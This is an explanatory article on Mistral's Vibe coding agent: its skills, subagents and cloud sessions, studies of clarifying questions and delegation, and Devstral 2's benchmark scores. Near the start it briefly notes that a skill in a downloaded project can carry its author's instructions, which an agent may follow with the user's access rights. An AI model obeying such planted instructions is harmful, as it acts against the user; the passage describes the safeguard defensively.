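|---|---|
| `~/.vibe/skills/` and `~/.agents/skills/` | All of the user's projects |
| `.vibe/skills/` and `.agents/skills/` in the project | That project, if the user has marked its folder as trusted |
| Any folder listed under `skill_paths` in the settings | Wherever those settings apply |

The trust requirement exists because a skill inside a downloaded project contains instructions by whoever wrote that project, and the agent may follow them with the user's access rights. Users can also switch skills on or off by name or pattern, so `test-*` covers every skill whose name starts with "test-".

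Skills follow a shared specification called Agent Skills, and the `.agents/skills/` folder comes from it too. A team can keep one copy of its release instructions there, and other coding agents that support the specification should be able to read it. Some details may not carry over. For example, the optional `allowed-tools` list contains tool names, which differ between agents and have changed within Vibe.

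Mistral has since added more slash commands. NewReleases' *pypi mistral-vibe 2.9.5* lists `/loop`, which repeats a prompt or another slash command at a set interval. By September, Vibe included a skill for writing skills, under the command `/vibe:skill-creator`. In November, Mistral added skills and subagents to Studio, its platform for building business applications, according to Releasebot's *Mistral Release Notes* (2026).

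### What was new compared with rivals

VentureBeat called the multiple-choice questions "a departure from the behavior of many AI coding tools", which try to infer what the developer means. The article doesn't name any of these tools or describe a comparison. "Many" also means that some rivals may already have asked questions, so the remark is weak evidence that Mistral was first. Mistral did not claim to be first in its announcement, writing only that Vibe would offer options instead of guessing.

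Custom subagents were not new when Vibe 2.0 launched in January. On the day of the launch, Spring (2026), the project behind a widely used Java framework, published a guide to building them. The guide describes them as Markdown files that developers typically store in `.claude/agents/`, following Claude Code's file layout. One of its examples is a code reviewer that may read and search but not edit.

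The two formats contain much the same information:

| | Format in Spring's guide | Vibe's format |
|---|---|---|
| File type | Markdown with metadata at the top | TOML, a format for settings |
| When to use it | `description` | `description` |
| Permitted tools | `tools` | `enabled_tools` |
| Forbidden tools | `disallowedTools` | `disabled_tools` |
| Model | `model` | `active_model` |

A developer who moved from Claude Code to Vibe would have had to rewrite each subagent, but the translation is mostly mechanical. Skills need less work because Vibe adopted the shared format, which also means Mistral could not claim skills as its own idea. Vibe had already supported them for some weeks before 2.0.

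The three additions were new to Vibe, and they brought it closer to what developers could expect from a coding agent, in keeping with the standard pattern Willison had seen in the first version. Vibe's public code was a more distinctive advantage than these features. Unlike with Claude Code, developers could read the code to find out exactly what a subagent received or when the model was supposed to ask a clarifying question.

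### Cloud sessions

None of these additions solved the problem of working on several tasks at once, which Lacroix had raised in January. A subagent belongs to the session that started it, so both stop if the developer closes the laptop.

Mistral responded at the end of April by releasing remote coding sessions alongside Mistral Medium 3.5. Developers could start these sessions on Mistral's servers from the terminal or Le Chat and run several in parallel, according to InfoQ's *Mistral Adds Remote Agents and Work Mode to Le Chat* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Cursor already had similar services. On 28 May, Mistral added a separate web page, now called Vibe Code Web, for these sessions.

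Each session runs in a temporary cloud sandbox. According to Mistral's *Get started with Vibe Code Web*, the user creates a project from one or more GitHub code repositories. The agent copies the code into the sandbox, works on it, and produces a branch (a separate line of changes) or a pull request (a proposal to merge those changes), which the user reviews on GitHub. Mistral recommends the terminal agent for tasks that depend on local files or passwords, since the sandbox has neither.

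Several sessions can therefore work on the same code without overwriting each other's files, but the developer still has to combine the results. For example, if one session changes how `to_cents` rounds and another renames the function, the two pull requests will conflict.

### Moving a session with `/teleport`

Mistral's *Teleport from CLI to web* describes two ways to send work from the terminal to the cloud. The simpler one is to put `&` in front of a request:

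```text
& fix the rounding in prices.py and run its tests
```

This starts a new cloud session for that request and returns a web address where the developer can follow it. The second way is to type `/teleport` during a local session. Vibe summarizes the conversation and starts a cloud session from the current branch and commit (the latest saved state of the code), along with any uncommitted changes. If GitHub doesn't have the latest commits, Vibe prompts the developer for permission to upload them and cancels the move if the developer refuses.

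Mistral has described `/teleport` inconsistently. In its May announcement, Mistral wrote that the command moves a session "between your terminal and the cloud" and keeps the history and approvals intact. In the documentation, the move is one-way, and the cloud agent starts from a summary. The documentation is safer to rely on because it describes the steps in detail and lists the lack of a way back as a limitation. The descriptions may also differ because Mistral rebuilt the feature. NewReleases' notes for version 2.11.1 mention a "legacy teleport" and list a change that made the newer one carry uncommitted work as well. A later release, described in NewReleases' *pypi mistral-vibe 2.14.1*, made the command available inside code editors.

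As with compaction, the summary may leave out an early instruction. A developer can reduce the risk by repeating such instructions just before the move or by writing them into the project's instruction file.

Teleporting also requires a paid plan, a GitHub repository with Mistral's app installed, and a session that uses a model from Mistral's own service. Someone who runs Devstral on their own machine has to switch models first. The command sends the whole repository to a sandbox that Mistral manages, so a company that chose Vibe to keep its code in-house loses that advantage by using it. The cloud session runs on Mistral Medium 3.5, whichever model the developer was using locally.

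According to the documentation, a session can last 24 hours, but each command can run for only 30 seconds, compared with a default of 300 seconds in the January terminal agent. A test suite that takes two minutes would exceed the command limit, so the agent would have to run the tests in smaller groups.

Unlike scripted runs, cloud agents can ask clarifying questions, but a session times out if the user doesn't reply within three hours. A developer who sends a vague request in the evening may find the next morning that the agent stopped at its first question.

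## Experiments on asking, delegating and written instructions

Vibe's source code shows how the agent asks a question, starts a subagent or loads a skill, but finding out whether these features lead to better software takes experiments. Researchers ran many in 2025 and 2026, nearly all with other companies' models and harnesses. Most gave an agent the same tasks with and without the feature being tested, then checked the results with tests that the agent could not see.

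### Questions about incomplete requests

One of these experiments, *Dialogue-SWEBench* (King and Flanigan, 2026), included a Mistral model. It was based on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real GitHub issues. An issue counts as solved if the project's tests pass after the agent's change. King and Flanigan replaced each issue report with a short opening request that left out details needed for the fix. A second language model played the user and answered the agent's questions. It had the full report but could not run code.

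King and Flanigan ran four models in OpenHands, an open-source harness, under three sets of instructions. The first set came with OpenHands. The second told the agent to clear up ambiguities with the user. The third, which King and Flanigan designed, told the agent to list the details it needed, mark the missing ones as unknown and fill them in through conversation. The agent had a tool for messaging the user under all three.

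| Model | OpenHands as supplied | Prompted to clear up ambiguities | Prompted to list missing details |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 47.5% | 54.6% | 58.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 34.3% | 54.2% | 58.8% |
| Devstral Small 2 | 26.8% | 42.2% | 38.6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder (30B) | 23.2% | 25.4% | 32.3% |

Devstral Small 2 solved about 15 more issues in every hundred, and needed an average of 72 steps instead of 81, when its prompt included instructions to ask the user. It could message the user with or without these instructions, so the gain came from the instructions rather than the messaging tool. Even so, in 23–34% of its dialogues it used up its 100 steps without replying to the user.

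To check that the answers mattered, King and Flanigan repeated 50 of the problems with a user who was never available. Devstral's score fell from 42% to 32%, a difference of only five problems, and GPT-5-mini's fell from 68% to 40%.

In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured how well agents can recover missing information by asking questions. They had GPT-4o shorten the same 500 issues, then compared agents that received the full issue, only the short version, or the short version and a simulated user they had to question. When required to ask questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the score it got with the full issues, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%. The researchers made questions compulsory because the models hardly ever asked any otherwise.

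In a second experiment, asking was optional. The agents received a mixture of full and shortened issues, with more or less encouragement to ask:

| Model | Encouragement | Short issues on which it failed to ask | Full issues on which it asked needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Neutral | 44% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Strong | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Neutral | 81% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Strong | 10% | 36% |
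| Llama 3.1 70B | Neutral | 57% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Strong | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | Either | 100% | 0% |

Strong encouragement to ask reduced both kinds of error in Claude Sonnet 4, made Claude Sonnet 3.5 ask too often and had no effect on Qwen 3 Coder. Vibe similarly tells its model not to hesitate to ask, but these results don't predict how Devstral 2 would respond. The results are also limited because Vijayvargiya and colleagues counted only questions in the first three turns, and their shortened issues contained fewer code snippets and error messages than real incomplete reports.

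Newer models still miss most gaps when they have to find them during the work. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) hid three to five gaps in each of 300 tasks, half of them software problems and half database queries. One gap was an unspecified fallback value that a parser needed. On the software tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 67–85% of cases when they had all the information, but in only 1–9% when they had to ask for what was missing. They closed only 24–36% of the gaps, and 43–74% of their questions did not concern a gap.

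Success drops so steeply partly because one open gap is enough to fail a task. If an agent has a 0.36 probability of closing each of four gaps, independently of the others, it closes all four in 0.36⁴, or about 1.7%, of attempts. Trinh and colleagues also kept only tasks that models could almost never solve without asking, so their result applies to requests where a good guess doesn't help, and not all vague requests are like that.

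They also tested when to ask. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 normally closed 61% of the gaps, but it closed only 11% when it had to ask from the task description alone, without looking at the database. Vijayvargiya and colleagues saw a similar advantage in exploring first. The Claude Sonnet models read the code and then asked about what they could not find there, and Claude Sonnet 4 obtained almost as much information with four questions as Qwen 3 Coder did with six. Vibe 2.0's instructions to the model were to ask early, which could be poor advice if the model asks before opening any files.

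Questions before coding can still be worth a great deal. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, built 100 tasks from software jobs on the freelance platform Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. The agents could inspect the supplied files and question a simulated client for as long as they liked, but had to finish before they started to code. Li and colleagues compared three conditions for two of their nine models:

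| Model | No questions | Questions before coding | Complete requirements from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking questions closed more than half of the performance gap between agents that didn't ask and agents that had complete requirements. In this experiment, the agents were instructed to ask about critical details, such as how to start the program and what it should output. The tests depend on those details, so some programs written without asking may have worked but failed because they had the wrong interface. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest of the nine models, completed 67% of the tasks after asking.

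The harm from needless questions is harder to measure, because a simulated user does not lose patience or forget what they were doing. King and Flanigan describe a case where GPT-5 sent a long list of questions about a fix that should have taken a developer less than 15 minutes. The simulated user answered two. GPT-5 did not repeat an unanswered question about invalid input, and then handled that input wrongly. More questions can also lower success directly. In *Eliciting Specifications* (2026), agents could ask questions before another model wrote a formal specification, and the setup with Claude Sonnet 5 did worse when the limit was ten questions.

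In everyday use, though, agents seem to ask too few questions more often than too many. King and Flanigan cite *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions in which agents asked for clarification only 1–2% of the time and users corrected or rejected their output 44% of the time.

### One agent or several

Coding agents delegate far more readily than they ask questions. The agent handed at least one task to a subagent in 48% of the Claude Code sessions in *SWE-chat*.

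Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026), in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, tested whether delegating to subagents is worthwhile. They drew 30 random tasks from each of two benchmarks, NL2Repo and ProgramBench, in which an agent builds a whole library or program. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, attempted the tasks first alone and then with permission to delegate. In a third setup, the subagents ran on a cheaper model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

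| | One agent | Subagents on the same model | Subagents on a cheaper model |
|---|---|---|---|
| NL2Repo, tests passed | 67.7% | 70.6% | 65.3% |
| NL2Repo, cost per task | $3.02 | $11.56 | $5.12 |
| ProgramBench, tests passed | 76.2% | 77.4% | 74.0% |
| ProgramBench, cost per task | $5.69 | $18.32 | $6.08 |

Using subagents on the same model raised the score by one to three points but cost more than three times as much. At equal cost, a single agent did as well or better. Two runs of the same setup on the same ProgramBench task differed by about seven points on average, so a difference on any one task is weak evidence. The small average gain did appear again with two later models, though. Subagents on the cheaper model cost more than a single agent and lowered the score. But Codex's subagents were building software, so cheap subagents that only search, which Vibe now also allows, might do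 better.

These costs are consistent with the earlier example, in which delegation halved the number of input tokens. That example involved a single search in the middle of a long session, a case Lyu and colleagues did not test separately. In their experiment, the main agent started a median of seven to ten subagents, and each subagent's conversation added to the cost.

*Subagents vs Agent Skills* (2026) describes the same trade-off. With stronger models such as GPT-5.3 Codex and Kimi K2.6, subagents reduced the size of the largest context on over 80% of tasks but generally used more tokens in total. Delegation helped only if the instructions specified exactly what the subagent would receive and return. In Vibe, that information has to be in the task text or the subagent's profile.

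#### When a separate context helps

On 16 hard ProgramBench tasks, subagents raised GPT-5.6 Sol's average score by 8.8 points, from a baseline of 56.4%, and its cost by 275%. ProgramBench gives the agent a working copy of the program it has to rebuild, and the single agent often stopped before it had thoroughly compared its own version with that copy. Lyu and colleagues therefore told the single agent to try out the working copy first and check against it at the end. This raised its score by 6.7 points and its cost by 50%, so much of the benefit of delegation came from extra checking. GPT-6.1 Sol already checked more on its own, and subagents raised its score by only 2.8 points.

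Starting with an empty context also had some value. Lyu and colleagues took code that a single agent had worked on for 8 to 12 hours and continued it once in the old conversation and once in a series of new ones. The new conversations made faster progress over the first hour in all six comparisons, but only one ended with a clearly higher score. In that case, the agent in the old conversation had spent the first hour on syntax highlighting, the only open item in its notes. A Vibe user whose session keeps repeating itself without progress can get the same benefit by starting a new session, without using a subagent.

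#### What gets lost in the handover

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gives a formal argument for keeping work in one context. Let C be everything a single agent has in its context, M a message derived from it, and Y the correct answer. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I(Y; C) is the amount of information that C contains about Y. A summary can lose relevant information, but it cannot add any that was not in the original. Suppose that a comment in `prices.py` explains that the shop rounds loyalty points down on purpose. If the subagent reports the rounding but leaves out the comment, the main agent may "correct" a function that was right.

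The inequality assumes an ideal reader who makes full use of C. Language models often fail to do this when the context is long, so a short report or a fresh conversation can still lead to better work. The formal result therefore does not settle the question for coding, and the paper's experiments use multi-step reasoning questions.

Lyu and colleagues observed a loss of this kind when several agents built an interpreter for the programming language Lua. The main agent wrote the core and gave each of nine standard libraries to a subagent. Two of the libraries needed access to a part of the core that no agent had provided. The missing access accounted for 69 of the 76 tests that the joint version failed but the single agent's version passed.

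Agents that work side by side have even more trouble. In *CooperBench* (2026), two agents that each added one feature succeeded less often than one agent that added both, and exchanging messages did not help. Success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. This setup is closer to several Vibe web sessions working on the same code than to a subagent, which reports to a main agent that can combine the results.

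Ordinary bug fixes offer less work to split among agents. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared one agent with four kinds of team on several types of work. On SWE-bench Verified, the teams' average scores were 2–15% lower than the single agent's, in relative terms. On financial analysis, which splits easily into separate inquiries, the best kind of team scored 81% higher than the single agent. The software result comes from eight models with only 20 issues per setup, so one issue changes a model's score by five percentage points. The budgets were also only roughly equal. Kim and colleagues matched the maximum number of iterations, but *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) points out that they reported matching tokens only on average and described no limit for each task.

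The number of subagents matters too. *BOAD* (2025), which presents a method for designing subagents automatically, reports that the best two subagents solved 20.0% of the issues in a related benchmark, SWE-bench Live, compared with 16.3% for one and 13.7% for five. Vibe's current default limit of 32 simultaneous subagents is far higher than these results support for fixing a bug.

### Skills and instruction files

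The largest gains from written instructions come from skills written by people who know the work. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and harness on 87 tasks from eight fields, with three runs per task in each condition. Skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and all 18 combinations improved. On the 16 software engineering tasks, the rate rose from 37.6% to 49.2%. This was the second-smallest gain of the eight fields, which Li and colleagues suggest is because models already know more about software from their training. In the natural sciences, the gain was 28.8 percentage points.

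A team's own skills will probably help less. Li and colleagues rejected candidate tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, which raised the average. They also supplied skills chosen for each task, whereas an agent in ordinary use has to choose from whatever its user has installed. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) proposes an experiment comparing hand-picked skills with automatic selection from a library, but does not yet report results. The comparison matters for Vibe because its users can choose a skill themselves with a slash command, just as Li and colleagues chose the skills in their study.

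In the three combinations that Li and colleagues tested, skills that agents wrote for themselves lowered the success rate by 8.1 to 11.5 points compared with using no skills. Sometimes the agent never found the skill it had written, sometimes writing it took effort away from the task, and sometimes the instructions were wrong. Vibe's `/vibe:skill-creator` also has an agent draft skills, though a developer can correct the draft before using it.

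Many projects also have an instruction file for coding agents, often called AGENTS.md. Unlike a skill, it goes into the context whether or not the task needs it. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested such files on 300 SWE-bench issues and 138 tasks from 12 less familiar Python projects. The study used four models in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, with one run per task.

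Agent-generated files lowered the success rate by 0.5% on the first set and 2% on the second, but neither drop is statistically significant. They also raised costs by 20% and 23%, respectively. Files written by the projects' developers raised the success rate by 2.4%. That gain could also be due to chance, but these files did significantly better than the generated ones.

The agents generally followed the files, which led them to run more tests and explore more of the code, and this was one reason for the higher cost. General overviews of a project did not help. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend including only requirements that the README does not already cover, such as unusual conventions. Their tests checked whether the code worked, so they would have missed much of the benefit of a file that makes an agent follow a team's style.

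*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) likewise reports no measurable gain in correctness on three Python projects, although the sample was too small to rule out a gain of up to 10–15 points. One way of supplying the files did reduce unnecessary runs of the full test suite. These findings fit Mistral's decision to drop the file structure scan from Vibe's opening text.

### How far the results apply to Vibe

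None of the studies reported here used Vibe CLI. The only Mistral model in the results above is Devstral Small 2, which King and Flanigan ran in OpenHands. They did not test the larger Devstral 2.

Results can vary considerably with the harness. In *SkillsBench*, Claude Opus 4.7 with skills succeeded on 61.2% of tasks in Claude Code and 53.1% in OpenHands. For asking questions, the choice of model matters at least as much as the harness, as the contrast between Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen 3 Coder shows. The general findings are a safer guide than the percentages: missing requirements are worth asking about, running many subagents is expensive, and a skill needs to contain something the model does not already know.

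Testing Vibe's own features would require an ablation, an experiment that switches off one part of a system and leaves the rest unchanged. Because Mistral published both the harness and the weights, researchers can still run version 2.0 with Devstral 2. They would give it the same tasks with and without one feature:

- **Clarifying questions:** The tasks would include both complete and shortened issues, to count missed questions as well as needless ones. A simulated user would have to answer in an interactive session, since the question tool does not work with `vibe --prompt`.
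- **Subagents:** One condition would disable the `task` tool, and both would have the same token limit. Some tasks should be long enough to fill most of the context window, where delegation has the most to offer.
- **Slash commands:** This test needs three conditions: no skill, a skill that the model has to find among others, and the same skill called by the user.

The experiment would also have to be large. With 500 tasks per condition and a success rate near 50%, the standard error of the difference between two independent sets of runs is

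√(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.032

or 3.2 percentage points, which gives a 95% margin of about 6 points either way. A single run per task could therefore detect a gain as large as Devstral Small 2's from asking, but probably not one as small as Codex's from subagents. Comparing the conditions task by task and repeating the runs would narrow the margin.

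## Devstral 2 and its benchmark scores

The results of the experiments on asking questions and delegating varied widely between models, so Vibe 2.0 depended heavily on Devstral 2. Devstral 2 has 123 billion parameters, and its sibling, Devstral Small 2, has 24 billion. Both are dense models with a context window of 256,000 tokens, and the small one also accepts images. Mistral reported that Devstral 2 solved 72.2% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified and Devstral Small 2 solved 68.0%.

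### How Mistral trained the first Devstral

The first Devstral came out in May 2025, and its technical report is the best public account of how Mistral trains a model for agent work. It describes an older model with 24 billion parameters, so the details may not hold for Devstral 2.

In *Devstral*, Rozière, Neubig and colleagues (2025) started from Mistral Small 3, a general language model, and extended its context window to 128,000 tokens. Ordinary training text contains finished code but rarely the work behind it, such as running a test, reading the error and trying something else. To get examples of that work, they used the OpenHands harness to run an agent on SWE-Gym, a collection of programming tasks with tests. Each attempt produced a record of alternating reasoning and actions, and the tests showed whether the final code worked.

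The training then had three steps:

1. The model learned to imitate a large set of these records, which had passed a rough automatic filter.
2. It continued with only the records that passed the strictest filters.
3. It attempted more tasks itself, and the researchers used the results for policy optimisation, a kind of reinforcement learning that makes successful behaviour more likely.

A model trained in only one harness may do worse in another. For an updated version in July 2025, Rozière and colleagues therefore added imitation harnesses to the training and used two formats for tool calls.

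Test conditions also affect the score. The first Devstral solved 43.0% of SWE-bench Verified on its first attempt and 46.8% after further attempts at some of the tasks. With at most 30 rounds per attempt, the score was 36.8%. It reached 46.8% with 50 rounds and did not rise further with 100. In a separate experiment, the model solved 43.2% of the tasks on a single attempt and 62.0% in at least one of four attempts. Setting a low `--max-turns` in Vibe may similarly cause some repairs to fail.

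Much less is known about Devstral 2. The European Open Source AI Index's *Devstral 2* (2026) records no information on the training data, no training code and no technical report. NVIDIA's *Devstral 2 123B Instruct 2512* (2025), the page for a hosted copy of the model, lists the training data as "Undisclosed". Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Mistral repeated the three steps or whether the data included solutions to benchmark tasks.

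### How SWE-bench Verified scores a task

Each task in SWE-bench Verified comes from a resolved issue in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the issue's text and the code from before the fix, then edits the code without seeing the tests that will check its changes.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two sets of tests. The first set fails on the original code and should pass once the issue is fixed. The second set passes on the original code and should still pass afterwards, to catch anything the fix breaks. In the rounding example, a test in the first set would check that `to_cents(19.99)` returns 1999, and a test in the second would check that loyalty points still round down. The model gets credit only if its code passes every test in both sets.

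OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified in 2024. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench, with three engineers assigned to each task, and removed those with unclear descriptions or unfair tests. The remaining 500 tasks make up the benchmark.

Devstral 2's 72.2% therefore means 361 solved tasks, and the small model's 68.0% means 340. These 500 tasks are only a sample of the issues that a model might face, so the score has a standard error of

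√(0.722 × 0.278 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.020

or 2 percentage points. The 95% margin is about 4 points either way, from 68% to 76%. The difference between the two models is 4.2 points, with a standard error of about 2.9 if the runs were independent. On these totals alone, the large model's lead could be due to chance. Ollama, which distributes models for use on people's own computers, lists the small model at 65.8%, or 329 tasks, which may come from a different run.

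### The unnamed harness

Mistral's launch post does not specify the harness, the number of attempts or the limit on rounds for either score. The only harness it names is Cline, which was used for a separate comparison by human judges. It is therefore unclear whether the 72.2% was measured with Devstral 2 running in Vibe CLI.

Vals AI's *Devstral 2* (2025) lists a lower score from an independent run, 62.8% with a standard error of 2.16 points. That standard error matches 314 of 500 tasks solved, so the score is almost certainly for SWE-bench Verified, one of the four coding benchmarks Vals AI ran in December 2025. The two scores differ by 47 tasks, or 9.4 points. This is about three times the standard error of the difference, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

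Vals AI set the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is, to the 0.2 that Mistral recommends, so a difference in harness or limits is a more likely explanation for the difference in scores. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that after Epoch AI upgraded its harness, test environments and token limits in February 2026, the models it retested scored significantly higher.

Scores that companies publish for their own models usually compare combinations of model and harness, even if the chart shows only the models' names. The SWE-bench team tries to avoid this problem with its "Bash Only" ranking, which runs every model in the same small harness, mini-SWE-agent. In *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, Willison (2026) welcomed the team's full run from that month because the results did not come from the AI companies themselves.

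### Is Devstral 2 really five times smaller?

In its launch post, Mistral called Devstral 2 five times smaller than DeepSeek V3.2 and eight times smaller than Kimi K2, two Chinese open-weight models. This is true of total parameters, but both rivals are mixture-of-experts models, which divide part of each layer into many "experts" and send each token through only a few of them. Most of their parameters are therefore not used for any given token.

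| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Total, relative to Devstral 2 | Active, relative to Devstral 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral 2 | 123 billion | 123 billion | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5 | 0.30 |
| Kimi K2 | 1,000 billion | 32 billion | 8.1 | 0.26 |

The total parameter count determines how much memory a model needs, because the next token may require any expert. The number of active parameters roughly determines how much arithmetic the model does per token. Devstral 2 therefore needs far less memory than its two rivals but three to four times as much arithmetic per token.

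Lacroix told VentureBeat that a dense model is easier to use efficiently on a company's own machines and "requires smaller hardware to start". This is a good argument for a company with a single server and a few dozen developers. A mixture-of-experts model would fill much more of that server's memory, and with so few requests most of its experts would get little use. A provider that handles thousands of requests at once can keep all the experts in use, and then benefits from doing less arithmetic per token.

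NVIDIA's page confuses the matter by describing Devstral 2 itself as a mixture-of-experts model. The dimensions in ApXML's *Devstral 2 123B Instruct* support Mistral's description instead. ApXML lists 88 layers, each with one feed-forward network, the part that a mixture-of-experts model would split up. The approximate number of parameters follows from those dimensions:

- feed-forward network: 3 × 12,300 × 28,700 ≈ 1.06 billion per layer
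- attention, the part that relates tokens to one another: about 0.33 billion per layer
- all layers: 88 × (1.06 + 0.33) ≈ 122 billion

About another 3 billion parameters convert tokens into numbers and back. One feed-forward network per layer accounts for nearly the whole model, so it cannot contain additional experts.

Mistral also wrote that compact models "can match or exceed the performance of much larger competitors". The scores listed by Ollama bear this out on one benchmark more than on the others:

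| Model | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral 2 | 72.2% | 61.3% | 40.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 73.1% | 70.2% | 46.4% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 71.3% | 61.1% | 35.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.2% | 68.0% | 42.8% |

On SWE-bench Verified, the three open-weight models are within two points of each other, which is less than the sampling error. Devstral 2 scores close to Kimi K2 Thinking on the other two benchmarks. But on SWE-bench Multilingual, which has 300 tasks in nine programming languages, it is nine points behind DeepSeek V3.2. The claim that it matches much larger models is therefore better supported for Python than for programming in general.

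### Faulty tests and leaked solutions

Less than a month after Vibe 2.0 launched, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended that other developers do the same.

The first was that many tests reject correct solutions. OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each task. It found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One task, for example, is to add support for Python's type hints to a program that draws diagrams of code. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that is not in the issue, so a working solution that uses another name fails. In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for functions not requested in the issue. The remaining seven had other faults.

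The second reason was that models had been trained on the solutions, because the issues and their fixes are public and companies train models on public code. OpenAI had GPT-5 prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task, over up to 15 turns, to find out what they had memorized. All three reproduced details of original fixes. In one case, Gemini 3 Flash gave the new line of code and its location from the task number alone.

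OpenAI did not test Devstral 2 in this way, so nobody knows how much leaked solutions raised its score. Its weights are public, so other researchers could run the same kind of test on it.

If no model could solve the 82 faulty tasks, the highest possible score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The best score in February 2026 was 80.9%. By 1 September, according to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.0%, DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol 96.2%. A score of 97.0% is 485 tasks, so unless the tests have changed, Claude Opus 5 passed at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI considered extremely difficult or impossible. A more capable model may guess more of the hidden requirements, but Claude Opus 5 more likely passed so many because it had seen the solutions.

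The benchmark also covers a narrow part of programming. All 12 projects are in Python, and a few of them supply most of the tasks. In the original SWE-bench, the web framework Django and the mathematics library SymPy account for 1,236 of the 2,294 tasks, or 54%, according to figures Willison quotes. A high score is therefore weak evidence of how well a model would handle a bank's old Java or COBOL programs, which are closer to the private code Mistral had in mind for Vibe.

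By late 2026, few evaluators treated SWE-bench Verified as a measure of the best models. Vals AI has archived its ranking, and Epoch AI labels the benchmark "Flawed". Epoch AI earlier estimated that 5–10% of the tasks contain errors, but OpenAI's audit implies that at least 16% do.

OpenAI at first recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks, as a replacement. The best score on its public part rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported that about 30% of those tasks were broken too, and withdrew the recommendation.

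Despite the faults, the 72.2% that Mistral published for Devstral 2 in December 2025 is good evidence that the model could repair many ordinary Python bugs. At the end of 2025, that score was about five points behind Claude Sonnet 4.5's. The faults matter most for small differences near the top, such as 96% versus 97%, but the score is also weak evidence for ranking Devstral 2 against models that scored nearly the same.

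### Results on harder tests

Terminal-Bench is closer to what Vibe does, because the agent has to complete whole tasks in a terminal. The 40.5% in the table above is for an early version. The evaluation company Artificial Analysis later ran Devstral 2 on a harder selection, Terminal-Bench Hard. Design for Online's *Mistral*, which reproduces the company's results, lists a score of 18.9%. Design for Online's *Devstral Small 2* lists 16.7% for the small model.

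MEO Advisors' *Terminal-Bench Hard* (2026) ranked GPT-5.5 first on 7 June with 60.6%, followed by Claude Opus 4.8 with 58.3%. Devstral 2 trailed these two models on this test by much more than it had trailed Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified, partly because GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 are newer than Devstral 2.

The two Devstral models are only about two points apart on Terminal-Bench Hard, so the large model's extra 99 billion parameters helped little there. The extra parameters helped more on LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming problems, where the large model scored 44.8% and the small one 34.8%.

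Terminal-Bench 4.0 is harder still, and Opper's *Devstral 2* lists the model at 0% on it. Benchmark designers choose tasks that the best current models often fail, so a year-old model may solve none of them and still be useful for simpler work, such as repairing a rounding error or writing a test. The result shows how quickly the standard for coding models has risen. Artificial Analysis' *Devstral 2* now marks the model as deprecated and suggests Mistral Medium 3.5, its successor in Vibe, instead.

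### Mistral Large 4

Mistral released the weights of its newest large model, Mistral Large 4, on 29 October 2026, after three more weeks of reinforcement learning on the preview version.

Mistral's flagship, Large 4, is now a mixture-of-experts model, the design that Lacroix contrasted with Devstral 2's in January. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* gives its total size as 1.05 trillion parameters. That is more than eight times the size of Devstral 2 by total parameters, the measure Mistral used to compare Devstral 2 with Kimi K2. Large 4's context window, at one million tokens, is about four times as large as Devstral 2's.

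Maier (2026), in *Le Chonk on the Scales*, explains that Large 4 has 49 billion active parameters for each token, or 52 billion with the embedding and output layers, which convert tokens into numbers and back. Each token passes through four of 128 experts and one further expert that all tokens share. The preview announcement and the documentation give 49 billion, while Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, and the name of Unsloth AI's copy of the released weights, *Mistral-Large-4-1T-A52B-GGUF*, give 52 billion. The extra training did not change the model's size. On either count, Large 4 does less than half as much arithmetic per token as Devstral 2.

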